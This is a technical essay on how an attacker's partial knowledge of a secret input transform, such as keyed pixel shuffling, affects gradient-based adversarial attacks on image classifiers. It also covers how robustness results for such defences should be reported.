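# Attacker Knowledge of a Hidden Model Transform: Its Effect on Attack Success and How to Report Robustness

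## Hidden transforms, gradient attacks and levels of attacker knowledge

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, programs that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) gives a typical case, in which a neural network labelled a photograph "tabby" with 48% confidence, then labelled it "mosquito net" with 99.99% confidence after faint noise was added. The noise looks random but is calculated. A neural network is a chain of differentiable functions, so anyone with a copy can compute its gradient, which gives the direction of change in each pixel that raises the network's error, and then change each pixel slightly in that direction.

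One family of defences tries to disrupt the attacker's gradient calculation. The defender passes the input through a transformation before it reaches the classifier and keeps the details secret. Weights, internal representations and gradients can also go through a hidden transform. An attacker who does not know the transformation computes the gradient of the wrong function, and the resulting noise may have no effect. Attackers usually have partial knowledge, though. They may have read the paper that describes the method, stolen the weights or worked out part of the secret. In practice, it matters how quickly their attacks improve as they learn more about the transformation.

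### The attacker's problem

Write $f$ for the classifier and $t$ for the hidden transform, so that the defended system computes $f(t(x))$ on an input $x$. The attacker starts from an input with true label $y$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. The most common norm for images is $\ell_\infty$, which limits how much each pixel can change. Under this norm, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

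The standard way to attack this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. Their case is empirical: they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers that a cleverer search might have hit. With the transform written in, one step of PGD is

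$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f(t(x^k)),y)\big)\Big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the current image, keeps only its signs, moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign, and then applies $\Pi$, which pulls the image back inside the budget if it has strayed. The chain rule shows where the secret comes in:

$$\nabla_x L = J_t(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=t(x)}.$$

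The transform affects the attacker's gradient in two ways. It determines $z$, the point at which the attacker has to evaluate the classifier's own gradient, and its Jacobian $J_t$ (the matrix of derivatives of each output of $t$ with respect to each input) maps that gradient back to the pixels the attacker controls. An attacker who uses an estimated transform can get both the point and the Jacobian wrong.

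Suppose $t$ reverses the order of four pixels, and the loss is linear in the reversed pixels with gradient (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.4). Pixel 1 moves to position 4, so its gradient is −0.4, and the full gradient in the attacker's coordinates is (−0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5). A sign step of size $\alpha$ along this gradient raises the loss by $1.2\alpha$. An attacker who ignores the reversal steps along (+, +, −, −) and *lowers* the loss by $1.2\alpha$. This is an extreme case, since a random shuffle usually leaves some signs right by chance.

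### BPDA and EOT

Some transforms block gradients without keeping any secret. Rounding, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so $J_t$ removes the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. BPDA runs the real $t$ forwards and a smooth substitute backwards. If $t(x)$ stays close to $x$, as it does for a filter that removes noise, the identity function can be the substitute. They tried BPDA on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. The designers' own attack had left a classifier of small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 set) with 50% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to 0%. The attacker needs to be able to run $t$ on chosen inputs and needs a differentiable function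 that resembles it. On the defences where they tried using the substitute in both directions, the attack either failed completely or became many times weaker. BPDA therefore replaces unusable derivatives but does not reveal a secret shuffle, whose derivatives are usable once the shuffle is known.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with transforms that vary. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any viewpoint, so that camera angle and lighting play the part of $t$. The attacker draws many transforms $t_1,\dots,t_n$ from a distribution $T$ at each step and follows the average gradient,

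$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,L(f(t(x)),y) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y).$$

This requires the attacker to know $T$ and have a way to differentiate each sample (BPDA can supply one), but not to know which transform the target will apply. $T$ can be approximate. Nobody has an exact distribution of lighting, camera noise and printing errors, but the team's guess at one was good enough for a 3D-printed turtle to be classified as a rifle in most photographs. The drawback is a larger perturbation, which generally has to grow as the distribution widens.

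### Fixed keys, fresh draws and Kerckhoffs's principle

EOT is well suited to attacking a defence that redraws the transform for every input, but much less so to attacking one with a fixed transform. In a keyed defence, a short secret key picks one transform from a public family, and the defender trains the network on inputs that have gone through that transform. AprilPyone and Kiya's network works properly only with its own key. Averaging over other keys yields a perturbation tuned to a typical key, but the attacker has to beat the defender's particular key.

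A fixed transform, however, lets the attacker refine an estimate of $t$ over time, because every query, stolen file or leaked intermediate value bears on the same $t$. When $t$ is drawn afresh for each query, the attacker can accumulate information only about $T$, but can still submit the same image again and hope for a better draw.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply this rule to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, but they allow a small secret on two conditions: the defender can replace it easily, and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. Fresh randomness from a known distribution meets these conditions, but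 a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame many of the over-optimistic robustness claims of the past decade on poor evaluation of defences that relied on obscurity.

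A leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked algorithm, because the defender can draw a new key instead of inventing a new method. The possible keys can also be counted, unlike the methods a defender might have thought of. If the secret is the order of the colour values inside a block of 2 × 2 pixels, there are twelve values and 12! = 479,001,600 orders; for 4 × 4 pixels there are 48 values and about $10^{61}$ orders. But this count measures only the difficulty of finding the exact key by blind search, and an attacker may succeed with a key that is close to it.

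Keyed defences also meet the two conditions less well than ciphers do. AprilPyone and Kiya replace a key by retraining the network. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed a keyed permutation of all the pixels in an image in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. They accept that anyone who sees the permutation's output can easily discover the key, and they assume that protected servers or chips will keep that output hidden.

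### Five levels of knowledge

AprilPyone and Kiya's pixel shuffling is a convenient running example. The defender cuts each image into square blocks, uses the key to generate one random permutation, and reorders the values inside every block by that permutation, leaving the blocks in place. An attacker can have one of five levels of knowledge about this transform.

| Level | What the attacker knows | In the shuffling example | A natural attack |
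|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; unaware of any transform | Believes that the network takes ordinary images | PGD on $f$ alone |
| 1 | That a defence exists | Suspects some preprocessing, cannot say what kind | A spread of standard attacks, including ones that use only queries |
| 2 | The family and its distribution | Knows the block size and that one random permutation reorders every block | Averaging over invented keys, or training a surrogate with one |
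| 3 | A partial estimate | Has some positions of the permutation right | PGD through the estimated transform |
| 4 | The transform exactly | Has the key | PGD through $t$ |

A surrogate is a stand-in that the attacker can compute. A transfer attack is built on a surrogate and then used against the real target.

Level 0 is a very weak test. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call a defence's success against one a bare minimum. Level 3 covers attackers whose estimates of the transform vary widely in quality. In the four-pixel example, an attacker who has placed the outer two pixels correctly and swapped the middle two would raise the loss by $0.6\alpha$ per step, half of what full knowledge gives. An attacker with a worse estimate would gain less or nothing. A level 3 result therefore means little unless the tester reports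 how good the estimate was.

When the defender redraws the transform each time, a level 4 attacker would have to know the draw in advance, and testers rarely assume this. Athalye and colleagues (2018) give their "white-box" attacker the network, the weights and the defence, but only the distribution of the randomness, which is level 2. AprilPyone and Kiya also use "white-box" for a level 2 attacker, who knows the weights and the algorithm but has to guess the key. For a fixed transform without a key, "white-box" would mean level 4.

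### Weights, data and queries

The five levels describe only knowledge of $t$. Two attackers at level 2 can have very different options if only one has the trained weights. Because the shuffled network works only with its own key, the one with the weights can test a candidate key locally by shuffling a few labelled images with it, running them through the network, and checking whether the accuracy jumps. Without the weights, the attacker must query the live system or train a surrogate on whatever similar data is available.

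Attack success depends just as much on what the live system returns. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's output, distinguishes knowledge of the model from disclosure by its interface, and cites an interface that hides the parameters but returns the gradient with respect to the input. Such an interface would defeat a hidden transform, because the returned gradient already contains $J_t$, and an attacker at level 0 could run PGD without ever learning that a key existed. Outputs alone can also be enough. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which presents a method for embedding keys in image networks, acknowledges that someone who can observe inputs and outputs can construct adversarial examples by standard optimisation. It claims only that those examples will not transfer to a system with a different key.

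Papers often summarise all this as "grey-box", but the term has no settled meaning. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), the grey-box attacker has the architecture and the weights but is unaware of the defence. For Taran and colleagues, the grey-box attacker knows the defence in detail, along with the architecture and the data, and can observe the output labels, but lacks the key and cannot see inside the running system. These two definitions are nearly opposite, since the first attacker is at level 0 with the weights and the second is at level 2 without them. In *The Taboo Trap* (2018), the attacker knows the transform functions but not their parameters. *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers, uses the term for someone who knows the architecture and the training configuration but not the weights, and its definition does not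 mention knowledge of a defence. *Divided We Fall* (2025) uses it for anything between white-box and black-box.

The term "grey-box" alone does not describe a definite attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner criticized this vagueness in 2018 and instead listed the attacker's knowledge and access separately: architecture and weights, training algorithm and data, test-time randomness (the values or only the distribution), and query access with the type of output. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and reached a similar scheme. They record whether the attacker can query interactively, how much information each reply contains, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. A report can describe a definite attacker by combining a knowledge level with entries of this kind.

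### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly under attack within the budget:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(t(x_i+\delta_i))=y_i\big].$$

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. It sometimes equals one minus robust accuracy, but papers differ in which inputs they include in the denominator and what they count as the goal.

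AprilPyone and Kiya measured attack success on 1,000 images that the defended network had classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is therefore roughly clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, ignoring the few images that an attack happens to correct. In their shuffling results on CIFAR-10, under PGD with a budget of 8/255, blocks of 2 × 2 pixels gave 94.45% clean accuracy and a 9.80% success rate, while blocks of 16 × 16 gave 76.22% and 3.42%. The attack's success rate was almost three times as high against the small blocks, but the implied robust accuracy is still higher for them, at about 85% compared with 74% for the large blocks. This is because the network with large blocks misclassified more images before any attack, and the success rate excludes those images.

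Guo and colleagues instead count the share of all predictions that the attack altered, so a change from one wrong label to another is a success. The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. Out of 100 photographs of the 3D-printed turtle, the classifier called 82 a rifle, gave 16 some other wrong label and got 2 right. The attack therefore succeeded 82% of the time if the goal was "rifle" and 98% of the time if the goal was any mistake. When a transform changes with every input, an image can fool the system on one draw and fail on the next, so there is also a choice of how to count success across draws. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked a defence that randomly rescales and pads its input, and counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

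## How errors in the estimated transform reduce attack success: the theory

In the four-pixel example, an attacker who placed the two outer pixels correctly but swapped the two middle ones achieved half of what the exact transform would have allowed. This follows from a general rule that, for small perturbations, the amount a wrong estimate weakens the attack depends on a single number, calculated by comparing the attacker's gradient with the true one. The attack success rate depends on this number, the perturbation budget, and how far the inputs lie from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes.

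### The share of the effect that an attacker keeps

Write $\ell(x)=L(f(t(x)),y)$ for the loss of the defended system and $g=\nabla\ell(x)$ for its true gradient. An attacker who works through an estimated transform $\hat t$ computes some other gradient, $\hat g$. For a small change $\delta$, a first-order approximation treats the loss as a straight slope:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+\delta^{\top}g.$$

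The attack's effect is the second term, the inner product of the perturbation with the true gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) define the task of an attacker without gradient access as finding the unit vector with the largest expected inner product with the true gradient.

Take the $\ell_2$ norm first, which limits the overall length of the perturbation. An attacker who knows $t$ spends the whole budget along the true gradient, so $\delta=\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$ and the effect is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. An attacker with the estimate moves along $\hat g$ instead, and the effect is $\varepsilon\,\hat g^{\top}g/\|\hat g\|_2$. Dividing the second by the first gives the retained share,

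$$r_2=\frac{\hat g^{\top}g}{\|\hat g\|_2\,\|g\|_2}=\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. This cosine is the gradient alignment, and Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same result for attacks built on a surrogate. The length of $\hat g$ cancels, so the attacker needs only a direction.

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the best move changes every input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign, for an effect of $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, point out that the effect of a vector of signs is a sum with one separate term per input. A correct sign on input $i$ adds $|g_i|$ and a wrong one subtracts it. Let $w$ be the share of correctly signed inputs, weighted by gradient size:

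$$w=\frac{\sum_{i\,:\,\mathrm{sgn}(\hat g_i)=\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)}|g_i|}{\sum_i |g_i|},\qquad r_\infty=w-(1-w)=2w-1.$$

In the four-pixel example, the true gradient was (−0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5). The attacker had the signs of the outer two pixels right, and these carry 0.9 of the total weight of 1.2, so $w=0.75$ and the retained share is 0.5. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) instead uses an unweighted count of agreeing signs, which here would be two out of four and would imply that the attack has no effect. The two measures agree if all the gradient entries have the same size. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the sizes clustered together in the networks they examined, so the unweighted count may often be a fair approximation.

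Now suppose that the attacker knows a random share $q$ of the signs and tosses a coin for the others. Half of the guesses come out right on average, so $w=q+\tfrac12(1-q)$ and

$$\mathbb{E}[r_\infty]=2\big(q+\tfrac12(1-q)\big)-1=q.$$

The lucky and unlucky guesses cancel, so the attacker keeps the part they know. When there are thousands of inputs and no small group dominates the gradient, the share the attacker keeps in any one case stays within a few percentage points of $q$.

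The same estimate can have a different retained share under each norm. If an attacker knows the sign of every gradient entry but not its size, the retained share is 1 under $\ell_\infty$. Under $\ell_2$, it is the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector, which *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) gives as $\|g\|_1/(\sqrt{\|g\|_0}\,\|g\|_2)$, where $\|g\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. This is about 0.80 for a gradient whose entries follow a bell curve. Any reported share should therefore include the norm used.

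### From the retained share to a success curve

An attack that keeps 40% of its effect does not necessarily succeed 40% of the time. Each input has a margin $M(x)$, the smallest budget with which an attacker who knows the transform could change the answer. For a linear classifier with weights $a$ and offset $b$, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the margin in closed form:

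$$M_2(x)=\frac{|a^{\top}x+b|}{\|a\|_2},\qquad M_\infty(x)=\frac{|a^{\top}x+b|}{\|a\|_1}.$$

An attacker who keeps a share $r$ of the effect needs a budget of $M(x)/r$ to do the same damage. The input falls when $r\varepsilon$ exceeds $M(x)$, and the attack success rate is

$$S(r,\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[M(x)<r\varepsilon\big]=F(r\varepsilon),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the margins. Göpfert and colleagues call $F$ the margin curve when it covers all inputs and counts any change of answer. For an attack success rate in the sense used by AprilPyone and Kiya, $F$ should cover only inputs that the system classified correctly to begin with. If $r$ is zero or negative, the attack never succeeds, whatever the budget.

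So in a linear model, knowing less about the transform has exactly the same effect as having a smaller perturbation budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness–perturbation curve, which gives the share of inputs whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than $\varepsilon$. A defender who has measured this curve against an attacker with the exact transform can find the robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the transform less well by reading the curve at $r\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

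The ranking of two defences may therefore also depend on what the attacker knows. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings on a standard benchmark were unstable when they moved the budget away from its reference value. Under $\ell_2$, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 shifted by at least five places, and under $\ell_\infty$, all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two. They varied the budget and not the attacker's knowledge, but if the two are even roughly interchangeable, a defence that ranks higher when the key is withheld could rank lower once part of the key leaks.

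The distribution of margins determines the shape of the curve. If every input had the same margin $M$, success would jump from 0% to 100% as soon as the retained share passed $M/\varepsilon$. If margins were spread evenly between zero and $\varepsilon$, success would equal the retained share. Real margins vary a lot. In two-class problems built from CIFAR-10, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that the standard deviations of attack size across images are not much smaller than the means. With that much spread, success should rise gradually with knowledge and have no single threshold.

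When the perturbation budget is large, an attacker can succeed with only coarse knowledge of the transform. Suppose an attacker with the exact transform can fool 95% of inputs at a budget of 1/255, and the test allows 8/255. The budget is then eight times what that attacker needs, so any attacker who keeps an eighth of the effect also fools 95%. Under $\ell_\infty$, an eighth corresponds to $w=56.25\%$, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing at random. Measurements on real networks are consistent with this. Ilyas and colleagues fooled a classifier on more than 60% of images in a single step with a random 20% of the signs set correctly.

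The formula assumes that $r$ is the same for every input. This is true of a linear model but not of a network, where an average can be misleading. If the retained share is 0.5 on every input, a large enough budget would make the attack succeed on all of them. If the share is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half, the average is still 0.5, but success cannot exceed 50% at any budget.

### An illustration: a secret rotation

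Suppose a defender rotates each two-dimensional input by a secret angle before passing it to a linear classifier. The attacker knows the classifier's weights but has the angle wrong by $\theta$. The attacker's gradient is then the true gradient rotated by $\theta$, so under $\ell_2$ the retained share is $\cos\theta$. Suppose one input has a margin of 1.

| Error in the angle | Share of the effect kept ($\ell_2$) | Budget needed |
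|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 2 |
| 120° | −0.5 | No budget is enough |

The cosine is nearly flat around zero, so small errors barely weaken the attack. An error of 10° reduces the effect by 1.5%, so a rough estimate gives the attacker most of the benefit of knowing the angle. When the error exceeds 90°, the attack pushes the input further into its correct class, and a bigger budget pushes it further still. An attacker who can query the system would notice this and reverse the perturbation. With an error of 120°, the reversed perturbation would have half the effect of a perfectly aligned one.

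The angle $\theta$ between two gradients also determines how often they disagree on whether a random step raises the function. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), a paper on defending against attackers who see only scores, includes a lemma that puts the probability of disagreement at $\theta/\pi$. An attacker whose estimated gradient is off by 30°, 60° or 120° would therefore misjudge one random step in six, one in three or two in three, respectively.

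Under $\ell_\infty$, the retained share changes in jumps as the gradient rotates, because only the signs count. If the true gradient is (0.8, 0.6), turning it anticlockwise by 30° leaves both signs positive, and the attacker loses nothing. Turning it by 60° flips the first sign, and the retained share drops to (0.6 − 0.8)/1.4, or −0.14, where it remains at 120°. These jumps are large in two dimensions but average out over thousands of input dimensions. If the entries of the two gradients jointly follow a bell curve, the expected $\ell_\infty$ share equals the cosine.

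### An illustration: a secret permutation

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose the defender puts these values in a secret order and feeds them to a linear classifier whose weights average zero. The attacker knows the weights and has a partial estimate of the order. The attacker's gradient is correct at each position where the estimate is right, and every other position has an entry from elsewhere in the gradient, which on average neither helps nor hurts. The expected alignment between the attacker's gradient and the true one is therefore the share of positions that the attacker knows, or 0.1 for 307 positions and 0.5 for 1,536.

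A completely random guess has an expected alignment of zero, though any one guess will typically be off by about $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.018$ in either direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove in *Robustness of classifiers* that noise in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt d$ times larger than the worst-case perturbation to change a linear classifier's answer, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Here $\sqrt d$ is about 55. For an image with an $\ell_2$ margin of 0.5, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who knows the exact order needs a perturbation of length 0.5, one who knows half of the positions needs 1, and one who knows a tenth needs 5. An attacker who guesses at random needs about 28, which is as large as moving every value by half of its range.

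To turn these shares into success rates, we assume that margins follow an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, which gives $S=1-e^{-r\varepsilon/\mu}$. This distribution is a convenient approximation of the wide spread seen in practice, because its standard deviation equals its mean.

| What the attacker has | Share kept | Success at $\varepsilon=\mu$ | Success at $\varepsilon=4\mu$ | Success at $\varepsilon=16\mu$ |
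|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact order | 1 | 63% | 98% | 100% |
| 50% of the positions | 0.5 | 39% | 86% | 100% |
| 10% of the positions | 0.1 | 10% | 33% | 80% |
| A random order that happens to help | 0.018 | 2% | 7% | 25% |

Half of all random orders have a negative alignment and never succeed, so the last row describes the luckier half.

The 10% row should worry a defender most, because the attack succeeds four times out of five at the largest budget even though the attacker has learned only 307 positions. The remaining values still have more than $10^{8300}$ possible orders, so searching for the full key is as hopeless as before.

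Attackers can often do better than these figures if they know which parts of their estimate are right. Under $\ell_2$, they can put the whole budget on the known positions and leave the others unchanged. This raises the retained share from $q$ to about $\sqrt q$, which is 0.32 when they know a tenth of the positions and 0.71 when they know half. Fawzi and colleagues show more generally that when an attacker searches for the worst perturbation inside a random subspace with $m$ dimensions, the necessary budget grows by a factor of only $\sqrt{d/m}$. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs about ten times the minimum budget. Under $\ell_\infty$, attackers get no such gain, because the budget for one pixel cannot be moved to another and leaving a pixel unchanged has the same expected value as guessing its sign.

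A permutation also does not hide anything it leaves unchanged. If the weights do not average zero, brightening or darkening the whole image changes the score, whatever the order of the pixels. When the average weight is half the standard deviation, even a random order has an alignment of about 0.2.

Block-wise shuffling of the kind AprilPyone and Kiya use has the same weakness in every block, because the shuffle does not affect a change that is constant within a block. In a linear model with random weights, an attacker who knows only the block size (knowledge level 2) could restrict the perturbation to such changes and keep about $1/\sqrt k$ of the effect without guessing the key, where $k$ is the number of values in a block. This fraction is 0.29 for blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, 0.14 for 4 × 4 and 0.04 for 16 × 16.

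### Nearly right seeds and nearly right matrices

Knowing "most of the key" can mean knowing most of the permutation or most of the bits of the seed that generates it. In many keyed defences the key is a seed, a short number that a pseudorandom generator expands into a full permutation. These generators are designed to produce unrelated outputs from neighbouring seeds. An attacker with 127 of a seed's 128 bits right would therefore generate a permutation no closer to the defender's than a random one, and keep about 0.018 of the attack's effect.

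An attacker who has the trained weights can still find the missing bit easily by flipping each of the 128 bits in turn and testing each candidate locally. An attacker missing 20 bits at known positions has about a million candidates to check. Partial knowledge of a seed thus shortens the search but does not improve the gradient until the search ends, when the attacker goes from almost nothing to level 4.

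A matrix behaves differently. Suppose the transform is $t(x)=Ax$ and the attacker has $\hat A=A+E$. For a linear classifier with weights $a$, the true gradient is $A^{\top}a$ and the attacker's is $A^{\top}a+E^{\top}a$, up to a common factor. If the error term is at most a fraction $\eta<1$ of the true gradient's length, the angle between the two is at most $\arcsin\eta$, so the alignment is at least

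$$\sqrt{1-\eta^2}.$$

An error of 10% leaves an alignment of at least 0.995, and an error of 50% leaves at least 0.87. These bounds work well for rotations and other matrices that stretch all directions about equally. If $A$ greatly shrinks some directions, a small error in the matrix can be large relative to a gradient along one of them.

A permutation written out as a list of positions is closer to the matrix case, since swapping two entries in the list affects only two of the 3,072 inputs. The effect of a small error can therefore depend on the form in which the attacker recovers the secret. An attacker who reconstructs part of the list from leaked data is much better off than one who recovers the same proportion of the seed.

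### Where networks depart from the linear model

In a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to the transformed input is the same everywhere, so errors in the estimated transform affect the attacker's gradient only through the transform's Jacobian. A network's gradient depends on where the attacker evaluates it, and an attacker with a wrong transform evaluates it at $\hat t(x)$, which may be unlike anything in the training data. For instance, AprilPyone and Kiya's network may well misclassify an unperturbed image with half of the positions out of place. The gradient at that point need not resemble the gradient on a correctly shuffled image. An attack that stops as soon as its simulated target misclassifies the image could stop at the first step.

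The retained shares in the permutation example are therefore probably too favourable to the attacker for a deep network. The rotation example should be more accurate for small angles, because a slightly rotated image still looks much like the images the network was trained on.

Surrogates trained on altered data provide some indirect evidence. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained surrogates with four common kinds of data augmentation, including cutting patches out of images and blending pairs of images. All four made the surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's, and heavier augmentation generally reduced the similarity more. The mismatch was in the training data rather than the attacker's input, so the size of the effect does not carry over to errors in an estimated transform.

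Curvature is the other main departure from the linear formula. The first-order approximation uses the gradient at the starting point, and if the gradient changes direction within the budget, even a perfect starting gradient can be a poor guide. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded an extreme case in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against a one-step sign attack with a budget of 8/255 and tracked the cosine between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point nearby. This cosine compares gradients at two points in one network, not an estimated gradient with the true one. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training data. Accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. The one-step attacker had the exact gradient, which keeps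 100% of the effect under the linear formula, yet failed on most images that PGD could break, so low attack success does not prove that the attacker lacked knowledge.

Curvature can also let an attack succeed when the attacker's gradient is almost perpendicular to the target's. *TRS* (2021), a theoretical study of why adversarial examples transfer between models, shows that two classifiers can have almost perpendicular gradients nearly everywhere and still have decision boundaries arbitrarily close together. A perturbation that moves an input across one boundary may then move it across the other. Perpendicular gradients guarantee low transfer only if both models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the input changes.

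*TRS* also proves a lower bound on transfer of the form $C-k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, where $\underline{S}$ is the worst alignment between the two models over all inputs and $C$ and $k$ are positive numbers that depend on the models. The bound penalises small errors much more than the cosine rule does. At an angle of 10°, the linear model loses 1.5% of the effect, whereas the bound subtracts an amount proportional to $\sqrt{2-2\cos 10°} \approx 0.17$, because it must hold for the least favourable perturbation. The bound confirms that better alignment raises the success an attacker can count on, but it is too loose to predict a success rate.

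For their budget rule to hold in the nonlinear case, Fawzi and colleagues require the curvature of the boundary, multiplied by the input's distance from it, to be below roughly $0.2\,m/d$. This limit is stricter when the attacker can use fewer dimensions, because the attacker must then move the input further and is more likely to reach a curved part of the boundary. Several deep networks followed the rule closely in their experiments, so the linear model may describe ordinary image classifiers better than Andriushchenko and Flammarion's case suggests. However, none of those networks had a hidden transform in front of it.

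### Whether more knowledge always helps

It seems obvious that an attacker who learns more about the transform will do at least as well as before. For the best possible attacker, this is a theorem with a one-line proof. Let $I$ be the new information, and let a plan $a(\cdot)$ choose a perturbation for each value that $I$ might take. Then

$$\max_{a(\cdot)}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{success}(a(I),t)\big]\;\ge\;\max_{a_0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{success}(a_0,t)\big],$$

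because the plans on the left include those that ignore $I$ and always play $a_0$. Adding options cannot lower a maximum. The definition of adversarial risk in Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, has the same structure. It takes the highest success probability over a whole class of attackers, so enlarging the class can only raise the risk.

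The result holds only on average, since a usually reliable clue can still be wrong in a particular case. It also assumes that the attacker knows how reliable the information is and that the defender does not respond to the leak. If the defender does respond, the problem becomes a game, in which knowledge can have other effects.

Real attackers run particular algorithms, and an algorithm that treats its input as correct can do worse with more information. Suppose the secret rotation is 40°. A level 0 attacker, who does not know about the rotation, ignores it and keeps $\cos 40°$, or 77%, of the effect. A level 3 attacker, who has studied the defence, estimates the angle at 160°. The error is 120°, and because $\cos 120°$ is negative, each step moves the attack away from its goal. An optimal attacker with the same bad estimate would allow for error, perhaps by testing on the live system one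 perturbation that uses the estimate and one that ignores the rotation, then keeping the better one.

Zhang and colleagues found a less contrived example. They built transfer attacks on surrogates that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and varied the budget used in that training. Surrogates trained with a small budget produced more successful attacks than ordinary surrogates did, although their gradients matched the target's less well. With larger budgets, success fell again. They attribute this to a trade-off. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps the attack find a perturbation that also works on other models, but it makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's. In their account, the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment at small budgets.

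For a hidden transform, gradient alignment alone will therefore not always rank two attacks correctly. An attacker with a slightly better estimate and a jagged surrogate may be less successful than one with a worse estimate and a smooth surrogate. If attack success falls as the tester's estimate improves, the defender should suspect the attack algorithm before concluding that knowing less helps the attacker. The best attack at any level of knowledge must be at least as good as the best attack at lower levels, so a tester can always reuse the weaker attacker's perturbations and report whichever attack works better on average.

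### Robustness that depends on computational hardness

So far the attacker has lacked information. An attacker may also have all the necessary information but be unable to use it, and most modern cryptography relies on this. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message often has enough data to determine the plaintext in principle but would need an impossible amount of computing time. Garg and colleagues asked whether a classifier could be robust for the same reason.

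The paper sets up the question as a game. A challenger trains a classifier and draws a test input. The attacker receives the input and its label, may query the classifier, and returns an altered version of the input. The attacker wins if the altered input differs from the original in at most $b$ bits and the classifier mislabels it. In one version of the game, the classifier may also refuse to answer when it detects tampering, in which case the attacker loses. The paper compares attackers with unlimited computing power to attackers limited to polynomial time, the usual formal standard for feasible computation.

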